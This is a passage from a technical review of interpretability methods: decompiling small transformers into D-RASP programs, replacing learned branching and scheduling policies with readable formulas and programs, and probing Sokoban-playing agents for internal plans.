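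$Q$ and $K$ are learned matrices, and $A_1 = E^\top Q^\top K E$ has one row and one column for each token. Its entry for "a" and "b" shows how strongly a position holding "a" attends to a position holding "b". A person can read this table, whereas the individual numbers in a transformer's internal vectors usually have no clear meaning. Each term becomes one `select` line. The vocabulary comes from the network's own inputs, so nobody has to choose concepts in advance.

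Layer normalisation gets in the way. Before each attention or MLP step, it subtracts the average of a position's list and divides by the spread of the values. The spread depends on the whole list, so the parts of the sum no longer separate cleanly. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that multiplying by a constant $\gamma'$ can replace the division:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta .$$

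They train these constants so that the network's outputs change as little as possible. They prove that, if the assumption holds, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network.

The program is enormous, though, because every route information can take through the layers gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and each head needs a `select` line for every pair of variables. A one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes one of 16,201,616 lines.

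### Pruning the program and naming its parts

The second step removes whatever the output does not depend on. Each connection gets an adjustable gate. When the gate closes, a learned constant replaces the connection's value, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output close to the original network's. To avoid writing out millions of lines, Huang and colleagues first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then the routes through them, and finally the separate terms in each attention score.

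Next they try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with named operations from a library they wrote. For example, one library matrix means "the previous position", another means "the same token", and one function keeps only the largest entry in a list. If no named operation fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to simplify it. If none fits an MLP, they display sample inputs and outputs for a person to interpret. In the published programs, the library covered 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs, so most parts remain unnamed.

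The final program reflects additional training as well as the original weights. To make an MLP easier to understand, the method usually distills it into several smaller MLPs, each with a single input, by training them to reproduce the network's outputs. The training that simplifies the leftover matrices also uses the correct answers to the task, but it stops if agreement with the network drops too far.

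Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. The program agrees on an input only if every scored output token matches, so one different token in a copied list of 100 numbers makes the whole input a mismatch.

### Tracing a program that copies a list

One network learned to copy a list of numbers without repeats. Its input has a start marker, the list and a separator, after which the network writes the list again and finishes with an end marker. This is the recovered program, with descriptive names for the variables and the rules written as words:

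```
1. look_back  = select(reader=pos, source=pos, rule="one place earlier")
2. previous   = aggregate(look_back, token)
3. match      = select(reader=token, source=previous, rule="same token", markers="start marker")
4. fetched    = aggregate(match, token)
5. copy_score = project(fetched, rule="same token", markers="no score")
6. end_score  = project("fixed scores that favour the end marker")
7. output     = softmax(copy_score + end_score)
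```

In a `select` line, `reader` describes the position that reads and `source` describes the positions it can read from. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The `markers` part replaces the rule when the token is a marker. Lines 1 and 2 store the previous token at each position. Lines 3 and 4 then look for an earlier place where the previous token equals the current one, and fetch the token found there. Line 5 predicts that token unless it is a marker. Line 6 produces the end marker if nothing else has a high score.

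For the list 7, 2, 5, the program runs as follows:

| Current token | What line 3 looks for | Token fetched | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | a position after the start marker | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | a position after a 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | a position after a 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | a position after a 5 | separator | end marker |

The start marker has no position before it, so line 2 uses the marker itself as its previous token. In the first row, line 3 therefore finds two matches, the start marker and the 7, and line 4 averages them. The output is still 7 because line 5 ignores markers.

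Someone could write ordinary code from this description:

```python
def next_token(seq):
    wanted = "start" if seq[-1] == "separator" else seq[-1]
    for i in range(1, len(seq)):
        if seq[i - 1] == wanted:
            return "end" if seq[i] == "separator" else seq[i]
```

This function and the D-RASP program give the same answers on lists without repeats, but they differ on the list 7, 2, 7, 5. After writing the first 7, the function returns 2 because it stops at the first match, while the D-RASP program finds both 2 and 5 and gives them equal scores. The program therefore implies that the network will have trouble with repeated numbers, which never occurred in its training data.

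Researchers already knew this two-step pattern as an induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in language models in 2022. Here the method recovered it automatically, and every matrix in lines 1 to 5 matched a named operation. Huang and colleagues report that the final program copies correctly on 100% of inputs and agrees with the network on 94%. These scores are hard to reconcile with the network's own accuracy, which was at least 99.1% in every range of lengths they tested, because a network that accurate should almost always agree with a program that is always correct.

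### Programs and circuits

Researchers studying transformers usually look for circuits, often using inputs that follow one template, such as sentences of the same form and length. The resulting circuit may contain connections between particular positions, such as from the third token to the last. In the copying task, the token to fetch could be anywhere in the list, so this kind of circuit would need a connection from every position to the output. A longer list would need more connections, and the diagram would not show what they have in common.

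Line 3 of the program contains the common rule, which applies to lists of any length. The program is therefore a stronger claim than a circuit for lists of four numbers, because any list could prove it wrong, including lists longer than those the network was trained on. The circuit makes no prediction about lists of 100 numbers. This is less of a problem for circuits in graph networks, because every node uses the same weights.

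Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and measured agreement between program and network on inputs of up to 150. They did not prove that the two agree at every length, whereas Hara and Watanabe did prove this for their small relational networks. A transformer of this type has a fixed maximum input length anyway.

### Which networks became short programs

The experiments covered 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. For the languages, the network had to predict at each step which symbols could come next. The table shows some of the results. The sizes before pruning follow from Huang and colleagues' formula for the length of the full translation.

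| Task | Layers, heads per layer | Lines before pruning | Lines in final program | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 1, 4 | 56 | 3 | 99% |
| Most frequent letter | 4, 4 | 16,201,616 | 3 | 100% |
| Sorting numbers | 1, 1 | 20 | 5 | 90% |
| Copying, no repeats | 2, 1 | 132 | 7 | 94% |
| Copying backwards, no repeats | 4, 1 | 18,500 | 9 | 98% |
| Counting from one number to another | 1, 4 | 56 | 10 | 92% |
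| Brackets nested up to 4 deep | 1, 2 | 32 | 4 | 99% |
| Brackets nested up to 12 deep | 4, 2 | 389,096 | 14 | 99% |

The program for the most frequent letter computes the share of each letter in the input and outputs the one with the largest share. The bracket program also starts with shares. It uses "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, and an MLP turns the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker into these rules:

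$$\text{a allowed} \iff \#a - \#b < 4\,\#\text{start}, \qquad \text{b allowed} \iff \#a > \#b, \qquad \text{end allowed} \iff \#a = \#b .$$

There is always one start marker, so the network can use its share to compare the nesting depth with 4, whatever the string's length. After "aab", the shares are 0.5 for "a", 0.25 for "b" and 0.25 for the start marker. The extracted MLP gives scores of 32.85 for "a", 10.34 for "b" and −12.54 for the end. A positive score means "allowed", so the string may continue with either bracket but may not end, as the rules require.

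The 90% threshold applies after pruning, and agreement can fall further when named operations replace the learned ones. It fell from 92% to 80% for one network on a task with three interleaved majority votes, and from 94% to 86% for a second counting network, so the programs people read are below the threshold in both cases.

Decompilation succeeded mostly for networks that also worked on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues required at least 90% accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens:

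| | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

These counts use the network that generalised best on each task. The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were binary addition, copying strings with repeats, and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is even or odd. Network size doesn't explain the failures, because networks of similar size succeeded on other tasks.

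The link between generalising and being decompilable was less consistent when they trained ten networks with different random seeds for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. For the interleaved votes, two of the ten networks could be decompiled, although none generalised. For copying lists in which numbers can repeat but pairs of neighbours cannot, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

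The same experiment shows an advantage of programs over circuits. The ten networks for the most frequent letter had seven different pruned circuits but only one program, because the program does not depend on which head or layer performs the computation. Other tasks have more than one solution. An early version of one network that copied lists with unique pairs matched the two members of each pair separately and added the results. After more training, the network used an MLP to combine three tokens at once, and its program became more complicated. By contrast, the circuit in He and colleagues' Bellman–Ford network shrank during training.

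### Why some networks could not be decompiled

Huang and colleagues argue that networks that fail on longer inputs do not contain a short program, and that this reflects a property of transformers rather than a fault in the method. Part of the result follows from the test itself, which requires the program to agree with the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those the network gets wrong. A short program that solves the task correctly therefore fails the test if the network gets most long inputs wrong.

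To examine this, they took six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and measured agreement only up to 50 tokens. The method could now decompile three of the networks. For the other three, agreement remained close to zero once the layer normalisation was linear. These three solved the task at the lengths they were trained on, but in a way the method could not simplify.

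For five formal languages, the networks generalised but could not be decompiled, and the absence of an algorithm is less likely to explain these failures. One of the five is the language of brackets nested up to 3 deep. A short program for it exists, because the programs for depths 2, 4 and 12 all worked, and changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules above gives a correct program for depth 3. The network was right on 100% of test inputs, but replacing its layer normalisation with a linear step changed its answers too much. It may be using the division by the spread in layer normalisation to compute its answers, which D-RASP in this form cannot express. When Huang and colleagues put the original layer normalisation back and pruned again, most of the networks that had failed still needed many of their connections. This supports the view that their computation is spread out, at least when described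 in terms of heads and MLPs, but a different language or search might still find a shorter description.

The number of lines is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because an element-wise operation can contain any function. The program recovered for recognizing strings made of an even number of "a"s has five lines. Two find the position of the start marker, and a third passes that position and the current one to an MLP. The MLP does the whole task by determining whether the distance between the two positions is even. No named operation replaced the MLP, so people have to interpret it by looking at its outputs.

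A D-RASP program of about four lines could solve parity if its MLP could tell even numbers from odd ones, because dividing the share of 1s by the share of the start marker gives the number of 1s. The network trained on parity did not learn this. It was right on 93.9% of inputs at the training lengths and 63.2% at the longest ones. A short D-RASP program for a task can therefore exist without training producing it. The restricted versions of RASP used in the conjecture are meant to exclude such programs.

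Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be translated into a short program, because its training data covers grammar, facts and many different tasks. It may still contain short programs for particular tasks, and the induction heads found in real language models are one reason to expect this. Huang and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a language model.

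## Formulas and programs in place of learned policies for branching and scheduling

Translating a network's weights into a program is laborious and fails for many networks. Distillation instead fits a readable model to the network's choices. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VIPER, a well-known method for distilling policies into decision trees.

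Recordings of the network at work are not enough to fit a good tree. The tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore runs the current tree, looks up what the network would do in each state the tree reaches, adds these answers to the data and fits a new tree. It also picks training states in proportion to how much a mistake would cost there:

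$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ and the network then takes over, and $V(s)$ is the total if the network acts from the start. Each state's weight is $V(s)$ minus the lowest $Q(s,a)$. In a ball game, for example, the three possible actions might be worth 10, 10 and 9.9 points when the ball is far away, but 10, 10 and 2 when it is close. The weights are then 0.1 and 8, so the second state is 80 times as likely to enter the training data, and a small tree's few questions go mostly to states where the choice of action matters. On a version of the video game Pong, the tree scored as well as the network. For a simpler toy version, Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree never loses. The weighting improves the tree's play but makes the tree a weaker explanation of the network, because the two can differ wherever mistakes lose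 little reward.

Programmatic reinforcement learning looks for a policy that is a program from the start, written in a small language that people design for the task. Some methods still need a trained network to guide them, and *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. Others work without a network by changing a program at random, running it and keeping the change if the reward rises. According to Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, this research has mostly dealt with games and robotics and rarely with combinatorial problems.

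### Branch-and-bound and the choice of variable

Many combinatorial problems can be written as integer programs, which minimise a weighted sum of variables subject to linear constraints, with some or all of the variables restricted to whole numbers. Branch-and-bound, the standard exact method, first ignores the whole-number requirement, which makes the problem easy to solve. The resulting minimum is a lower bound on the sum for any whole-number solution. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 2.25, the solver creates two subproblems, one in which the variable is at most 2 and one in which it is at least 3, and treats each in the same way. It discards any subproblem whose bound is no better than the best whole-number solution found so far. The subproblems form a tree, and the branching policy is the rule for choosing which fractional variable to split on at each node.

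A small problem from *Rethinking Branching on Exact Combinatorial Optimization Solver* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why the choice of branching variable matters. The task is to minimise $-x_1 - 2x_2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \le 2.5$ and $-x_1 + x_2 \le 2$, where both variables are non-negative integers. Without the integer requirement, the minimum value is −4.75, at $x_1 = 0.25$, $x_2 = 2.25$. If the solver branches on $x_1$, the side with $x_1 \le 0$ gives the integer solution (0, 2) with a value of −4. The side with $x_1 \ge 1$ has a bound of −4, so it cannot do better and the search ends after three nodes. If the solver branches on $x_2$ first, the side with $x_2 \ge 3$ has no solution, but the side with $x_2 \le 2$ gives $x_1 = 0.5$ and a bound of −4.5. The solver then has to branch on $x_1$ as well, which makes five nodes.

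The best-known expert rule, strong branching, solves both subproblems for each candidate variable and picks the variable whose subproblems raise the bound most, usually measured by multiplying the two increases. In the example, both sides of $x_1$ raise the bound by 0.75. One side of $x_2$ raises it by 0.25, and the other has no solution, which counts as a very large increase. Strong branching therefore picks $x_2$ and gets the larger tree. On real problems it usually produces very small trees, but each decision takes so long that the solver is slow overall. By default, SCIP, a widely used open-source solver, uses strong branching only early in the search and then relies on records of how much each variable raised the bound before.

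In *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019) trained a GNN to predict which variable strong branching would choose, without solving the subproblems. Their graph has a node for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable appears in a constraint. Messages travel once from the variables to the constraints and once back, and the network then gives each variable a probability of being chosen. They trained it on 100,000 strong-branching decisions from 10,000 small problems. They avoided reinforcement learning because an initially random policy produces enormous trees, which makes early training extremely slow.

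Gasse and colleagues tested the GNN on problems such as set covering, which means choosing the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. On medium-sized set-covering problems, the solver took 42 seconds and 1,450 nodes with the GNN, against 60 seconds and 1,741 nodes with its default rule. Strong branching needed only 171 nodes but took 411 seconds. At the end of the paper, they said they would like to "dig deeper into the learned policies" and extract knowledge that would interest researchers in integer programming.

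### A one-line scoring formula

Kuang and colleagues looked for a formula that scores each candidate variable from 91 numerical features, such as the number of constraints that contain it. The solver branches on the variable with the highest score. To check whether a short formula was plausible, they first trained neural networks on auction problems, where the task is to choose which bids on bundles of items to accept. The networks matched strong branching's choice about 43% of the time, even with 80% of the features removed or with a single hidden layer of 16 units instead of three layers of 256. With no hidden layer, the match rate fell to 39.6%. These results suggested that a formula would need only a few features but could not be a weighted sum of them.

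Their method, Symb4CO, fits formulas to strong branching, an expert rule, without using the GNN. A recurrent network generates each formula one symbol at a time from the features, a few constants and operations such as addition, multiplication and logarithms. A formula's score is the share of decisions, recorded on only ten small problems, in which it picks a variable that strong branching also ranks first. Reinforcement learning then trains the network to produce more formulas like the best ones. Kuang and colleagues ran the ten highest-scoring formulas in the solver on a few other problems and kept the one that performed best.

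The formula for auctions is

$$s_{35}\, s_{57}\, s_{84}\, s_{85}\, s_{89}^3\, s_{90}\,(s_{85} + s_{89}).$$

According to their feature table, $s_{57}$ is the number of constraints that contain the variable, and $s_{89}$ is the distance from its current value to the nearest whole number. Halving $s_{89}$ divides the score by 8 to 16, so the formula strongly favours variables whose values are far from whole numbers. Two of the other three formulas also multiply the whole expression by $s_{89}$.

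These formulas are hard to re-implement from the paper alone. The table describes some features only in groups, so it shows that $s_{35}$ is one of 24 statistics about active constraints but not which one. The set-covering formula also contains the term $4s_{10}$, where the table defines $s_{10}$ as whether the variable is at its lower bound. Candidates for branching have fractional values and whole-number bounds, so $s_{10}$ should be zero for all of them. Either the term has no effect or the formulas and the table number the features differently. The released code would settle this.

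The deployed policy is also longer than one line, because it switches to the solver's default rule below the first 17 levels of the tree. The switch had little effect on medium set-covering problems, which took 87 seconds with it and 93 seconds when the formula was used everywhere.

The next table shows average solving times and tree sizes on medium-sized problems. In facility location, the task is to choose which warehouses to open and which customers each one serves. In independent set, the task is to find the largest set of graph nodes with no edge between any two of them.

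| Problem | Default rule | GNN, ordinary processor | GNN, graphics card | Symb4CO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 100 s, 6,116 nodes | 104 s, 3,382 nodes | 75 s, 3,382 nodes | 87 s, 5,623 nodes |
| Auctions | 23 s, 1,434 nodes | 27 s, 1,202 nodes | 16 s, 1,299 nodes | 15 s, 1,329 nodes |
| Facility location | 251 s, 369 nodes | 312 s, 597 nodes | 204 s, 597 nodes | 194 s, 534 nodes |
| Independent set | 178 s, 6,891 nodes | 708 s, 8,375 nodes | 146 s, 8,375 nodes | 139 s, 5,724 nodes |

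Most of the formula's advantage over the GNN comes from faster decisions. On the auction problems, the formula took 0.07 milliseconds per decision, while the GNN took 11.57 on a CPU and 2.84 on a GPU. The GNN still produced much smaller trees on the set covering problems, so it must be using something there that the formula lacks.

### A policy written by a language model

*LLM4Branch* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also dropped the expert. The language model DeepSeek-R1 receives descriptions of a similar list of 91 features, along with earlier programs and their results, and writes a new scoring program that uses at most ten features. The method discards the program if it produces much larger trees than the default rule on four small problems. Otherwise, it tries 50 settings of the program's numerical weights on the same four problems, tests the best setting on eight problems and stores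 the result for later prompts. After 200 rounds, it keeps the program with the smallest trees. The programs are thus fitted to reward, measured by the size of the solver's tree. One run takes six to ten hours and costs about $0.20 in language-model fees.

The program for independent sets is short enough to copy, with rounded weights:

```python
def score(objective, reduced_cost, fraction, constraints):
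    return (1.079 * objective
            + 0.238 * reduced_cost
            + 1.222 * 4 * fraction * (1 - fraction)
            + 0.946 * constraints)
```

Two of the four terms cannot affect the choice. `objective` is the variable's weight in the sum that the solver optimises, which is the same for every variable in this problem because every graph node counts equally. `reduced_cost` is always zero for a variable that lies strictly between its bounds, as every branching candidate does. The other two terms give higher scores to variables whose fractional part is in the middle of the range and to variables that appear in many constraints.

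For example, suppose candidate A has a fraction of 0.5 and a constraint value of 0.3, and candidate B has 0.8 and 0.9 (invented numbers). The remaining terms give A 1.222 + 0.284 = 1.51 and B 0.782 + 0.851 = 1.63, so the solver branches on B. The policy picks graph nodes that are undecided and appear in many constraints, and so usually have many neighbours. This makes sense because putting such a node in the set rules out all its neighbours at once.

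Re-implementing the program also requires a scaling step that is not part of it. Hou and colleagues scale each feature to between 0 and 1 across the candidates at a node. If they do this in the usual way, by setting the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1, the third term peaks halfway between the smallest and largest fractional parts among those candidates, which may not be 0.5.

The language model's comments in the code are not always reliable either. One comment in the set-covering program gives "better gradient flow" as the reason for a step, although the method never computes a gradient. Another labels a list of seven features "the 10 essential features".

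Hou and colleagues ran all the policies again on medium-sized problems, with a newer version of the solver:

| Problem | Default rule | GNN, ordinary processor | GNN, graphics card | Symb4CO | LLM4Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 54 s, 2,474 nodes | 75 s, 2,081 nodes | 34 s, 2,081 nodes | 46 s, 2,995 nodes | 38 s, 2,725 nodes |
| Auctions | 22 s, 1,408 nodes | 18 s, 1,294 nodes | 13 s, 1,294 nodes | 15 s, 1,844 nodes | 13 s, 1,648 nodes |
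| Facility location | 181 s, 148 nodes | 140 s, 343 nodes | 121 s, 343 nodes | 142 s, 372 nodes | 118 s, 353 nodes |
| Independent set | 147 s, 5,552 nodes | 119 s, 4,864 nodes | 111 s, 4,864 nodes | 521 s, 22,345 nodes | 62 s, 3,276 nodes |

LLM4Branch beat the default rule on all four problems and roughly kept up with the GNN on a graphics card. The largest conflict with the earlier table is on independent sets, where Symb4CO went from faster than the default rule to more than three times slower. Hou and colleagues don't explain the change, but they retrained Symb4CO, which may have produced a worse formula.

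The independent-set program picks the same variable as strong branching only 24.7% of the time, compared with 48.8% for the GNN, yet its trees on medium problems are a third smaller than the GNN's. When Hou and colleagues searched for programs that agree with strong branching, agreement on small independent-set problems rose to 39.4%, but the trees became four times larger. Imitating an expert more closely can therefore make a policy worse, at least when the policy is a short program that cannot imitate the expert well.

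They also tested each program on the three problems it was not made for. The programs beat the default rule in six of the twelve combinations and never on facility location, so their performance depends heavily on the type of problem.

Language models have since produced faster branching policies. *Evo-B&B* (2026) evolves the rule for choosing the next subproblem together with the branching rule. On one set of medium-sized problems, it took 97 seconds, against 126 for LLM4Branch and 184 for the GNN, although it built larger trees than either. *BiFE* (2026) also uses a language model to search for branching policies that run without a graphics card.

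The same kind of search can produce whole algorithms without starting from a policy. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, pair a language model that writes programs with an evaluator that scores them, and have found new methods for tasks such as packing items into bins. *Dream-COP* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used past searches to learn which program to revise next and when to stop. For the travelling salesman problem, the system wrote rules for choosing the next city. On 500 cities, the rules produced tours 13.2% longer than those of a very strong conventional solver, while tours from POMO, a neural routing policy, were 46.1% longer. On 50 cities, POMO did far better, with tours 0.4% longer than the solver's, compared with 9.5% for the rules. These programs are fitted to reward, here tour length, and do not describe how POMO chooses a city.

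### A readable rule for scheduling jobs

In job-shop scheduling, each job is a list of operations in a fixed order. Each operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and a machine can handle only one operation at a time. The goal is to finish the last operation as early as possible. Factories often use simple dispatching rules to decide which waiting job a machine takes next. "Most work remaining", for example, picks the job with the most processing time left.

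Hu and colleagues search for programs that switch between five such rules depending on the state of the shop. Their method, ProRL, randomly changes the structure of a program, tunes its weights and keeps the version that finishes earliest. It therefore fits programs to reward, without a network or an expert. People supplied the five rules and five features, each between 0 and 1:

| Feature | Meaning |
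|---|---|
| LD | how unevenly work is spread over the machines |
| AM | share of machines that are free |
| AO | share of operations that are available |
| JD | difference between the longest and shortest remaining job, divided by the longest |
| ST | difference between the longest and shortest remaining operation, divided by the longest |

This is one of the programs it found:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
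    use "most work remaining"
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use "least operations remaining"
else:
    use "shortest processing time"
```

Take an invented shop with two of four machines free (AM = 0.5), three of twelve operations available (AO = 0.25) and a slightly uneven load (LD = 0.3). The longest job has 20 hours left and the shortest has 8, so JD = 12/20 = 0.6. The operations take between 8 and 10 hours, so ST = 2/10 = 0.2. The first sum is

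$$1.00 + 0.237 - 0.42 + 0.30 - 0.504 - 0.368 = 0.245.$$

It is positive, so the program uses "most work remaining". If the 20-hour job and the 8-hour job are waiting for the same machine, the 20-hour job goes first. The next table, also with invented numbers, shows what happens when only ST or JD changes:

| JD | ST | First sum | Second sum | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | not needed | most work remaining |
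| 0.6 | 0.9 | −1.04 | 0.11 | least operations remaining |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.30 | −0.48 | shortest processing time |

A scheduler can learn from this when the program stops putting long jobs first. With the other values as in the first row, the first sum reaches zero at ST = 0.33, when the shortest operation takes two-thirds as long as the longest. Hu and colleagues suggest this happens because putting long jobs first could fill the machines with long operations and hold up short ones, but they don't test this explanation. Even a feature with a large weight has little influence if its value hardly changes during the day.

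The rule may not work for another shop, either. Hu and colleagues trained a separate program for each problem, using 10,000 practice schedules, so training was partly a search for one good schedule. On the largest problems in a standard benchmark, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, ProRL's schedules were 1.0% longer than the best known ones, compared with 7.1% for a neural network trained to choose among the same five rules and 3.9% for a conventional solver given an hour per problem. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the gaps were 9.1% for ProRL, 17.0% for the network and close to zero for the solver.

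### Explaining a network and replacing it

VIPER fits its tree to a network, so the tree's agreement with the network can count as evidence about what the network does. Symb4CO fits its formulas to strong branching, and LLM4Branch and ProRL fit their programs to reward. These formulas and programs are alternatives to a network, so their quality gives no information about how the network decides.

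This is easy to overlook with Symb4CO because Gasse and colleagues' GNN and the formula imitate the same expert, strong branching. In Kuang and colleagues' set-covering tests, the GNN picked a variable that strong branching ranked first in 53.9% of decisions, and the formula did so in 47.7%. Ignoring ties, the GNN and the formula could have agreed on anywhere from about 2% to 94% of decisions. Strong branching has a readable definition, but how the GNN predicts its result without solving the subproblems is still unexplained, and the formula is just another way to make that prediction.

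Slides from Georgia Tech in 2020 described a plan to train a GNN on problems such as minimum vertex cover (finding the fewest graph nodes that touch every edge), then use a readable model to explain what it had discovered. Kuang and colleagues considered turning a branching GNN into formulas but decided against it for three reasons. Formulas that pass messages through the whole graph would be slow to run, and fitting one to each part of the GNN would take a lot of training. Earlier successes with this approach also came mostly from physics, where messages between nodes stand for something simple, such as a force, and Kuang and colleagues doubted that this holds for branching. *Towards General Algorithm Discovery for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) produces formulas that work on the graph but learns them directly, partly because distilling a GNN piece by piece accumulates errors. In chip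 design, *A Graph Enhanced Symbolic Discovery Framework for Efficient Logic Optimization* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained GNN to guide the search for scoring formulas.

The argument for replacing the network is strong in branching. If a readable program solves problems as quickly as the network, a company can use the program and doesn't need to explain the network. The risk is also small, because branch-and-bound finds an optimal solution given enough time, whichever variables it branches on, so a bad policy only makes it slower. Replacement can even provide some of the knowledge that Gasse and colleagues hoped for. The independent-set program suggests that undecided nodes in many constraints are good choices, which is useful to know whether or not any network uses the same rule.

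But replacing a network with a formula doesn't help someone who already relies on the network and wants to know when it will fail. In Gasse and colleagues' tests, the solver finished 82 of 100 medium independent-set problems within an hour when it used the GNN, and all 100 when it used the default rule. A formula fitted to strong branching or to reward can't show what went wrong in the other 18. Symb4CO's search could be applied to this question by fitting a formula to the GNN's recorded choices instead of those of strong branching. Researchers could then measure how often the formula agrees with the GNN, including on the problems where the GNN does badly.

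## Plans and concepts inside agents that play Sokoban and chess

Researchers have traced the choices of a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban back to its internal activations and, in large part, to the weights that produce those activations. Fitting a program to a policy's choices, by contrast, does not examine the network's internals.

### Sokoban and a network without a built-in planner

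In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Stepping into a box pushes it one square ahead if that square is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the travelling salesman problem and probably harder. The levels used in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

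Guez and colleagues introduced the network, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. It has three layers, and each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of the 32 forms a channel, which is like a map of that number's values across the whole board. A layer updates a square by combining the values on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small grid of weights (a kernel) everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move, and each pass is called a tick. The values carry over from one move to the next.

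Training is model-free, meaning the network has no separate part for simulating the game and no search procedure. It learns only from rewards: 10 points for solving a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step. Yet its solve rate rises by 4.7% if it sees the first position ten times before it has to move. This suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb could also benefit from extra computation.

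### Two concepts that predict the agent's future moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside such a network. They say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on the result. They guessed that a Sokoban plan would consist of two concepts for each square:

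- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Each concept has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct labels come from letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

Bush and colleagues' probes read the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square and predict one of the five values, using only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network must have computed the information. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly helped, so each part of the plan is stored on the square it concerns. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions kept improving over the 15 extra ticks.

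To test whether the agent uses these values, they changed them. A probe has one list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each value $k$ of a concept. Adding that list to the network's numbers $g_{x,y}$ for a square pushes them towards that value:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k .$$

They built levels with a short and a long way to reach the same result. In one set, the agent could walk either way to the part of the board with the boxes. In the other, it could push one box to its target by either route. The agent normally takes the short way. Bush and colleagues added the list for "never" to squares on the short route at every step, and a direction to one square to start the agent or box on the long route. The intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. They used 200 levels of each kind, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals, and repeated the test with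 random lists of similar size:

| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of random changes to the agent's route have standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random changes also sent the agent the long way quite often. The clearest evidence comes from the box test in the third layer, where random changes almost never worked.

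Bush and colleagues also drew the decoded plans as arrows on the board at each tick. In their examples, several chains of arrows grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a chain leads nowhere, another replaces it. The researchers compare this to bidirectional search, a standard method that looks for a path from both ends. But these are selected examples, many on levels they designed for the purpose, and the probes do not show which weights make the chains grow.

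### Channels that store future moves

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found those weights. They studied a separate network with the same design, trained for 2 billion steps, eight times as many as the one Bush and colleagues used. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that the plan can be read directly from them, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means a box on that square will be pushed right.

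| Group | Meaning | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 |
| Agent movement | direction in which the agent will leave the square | 10 |
| Combined path | several directions together | 29 |
| Next action | the agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | mostly where the targets are | 8 |
| No label | no pattern found | 21 |

The first three groups are the path channels. To check that they hold the long-term plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what a channel had carried over from earlier and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

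Some path channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten moves, while others are long-term. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the second push in a long-term channel and moves it to a short-term one after the first push is done.

### How a plan grows and loses its last steps

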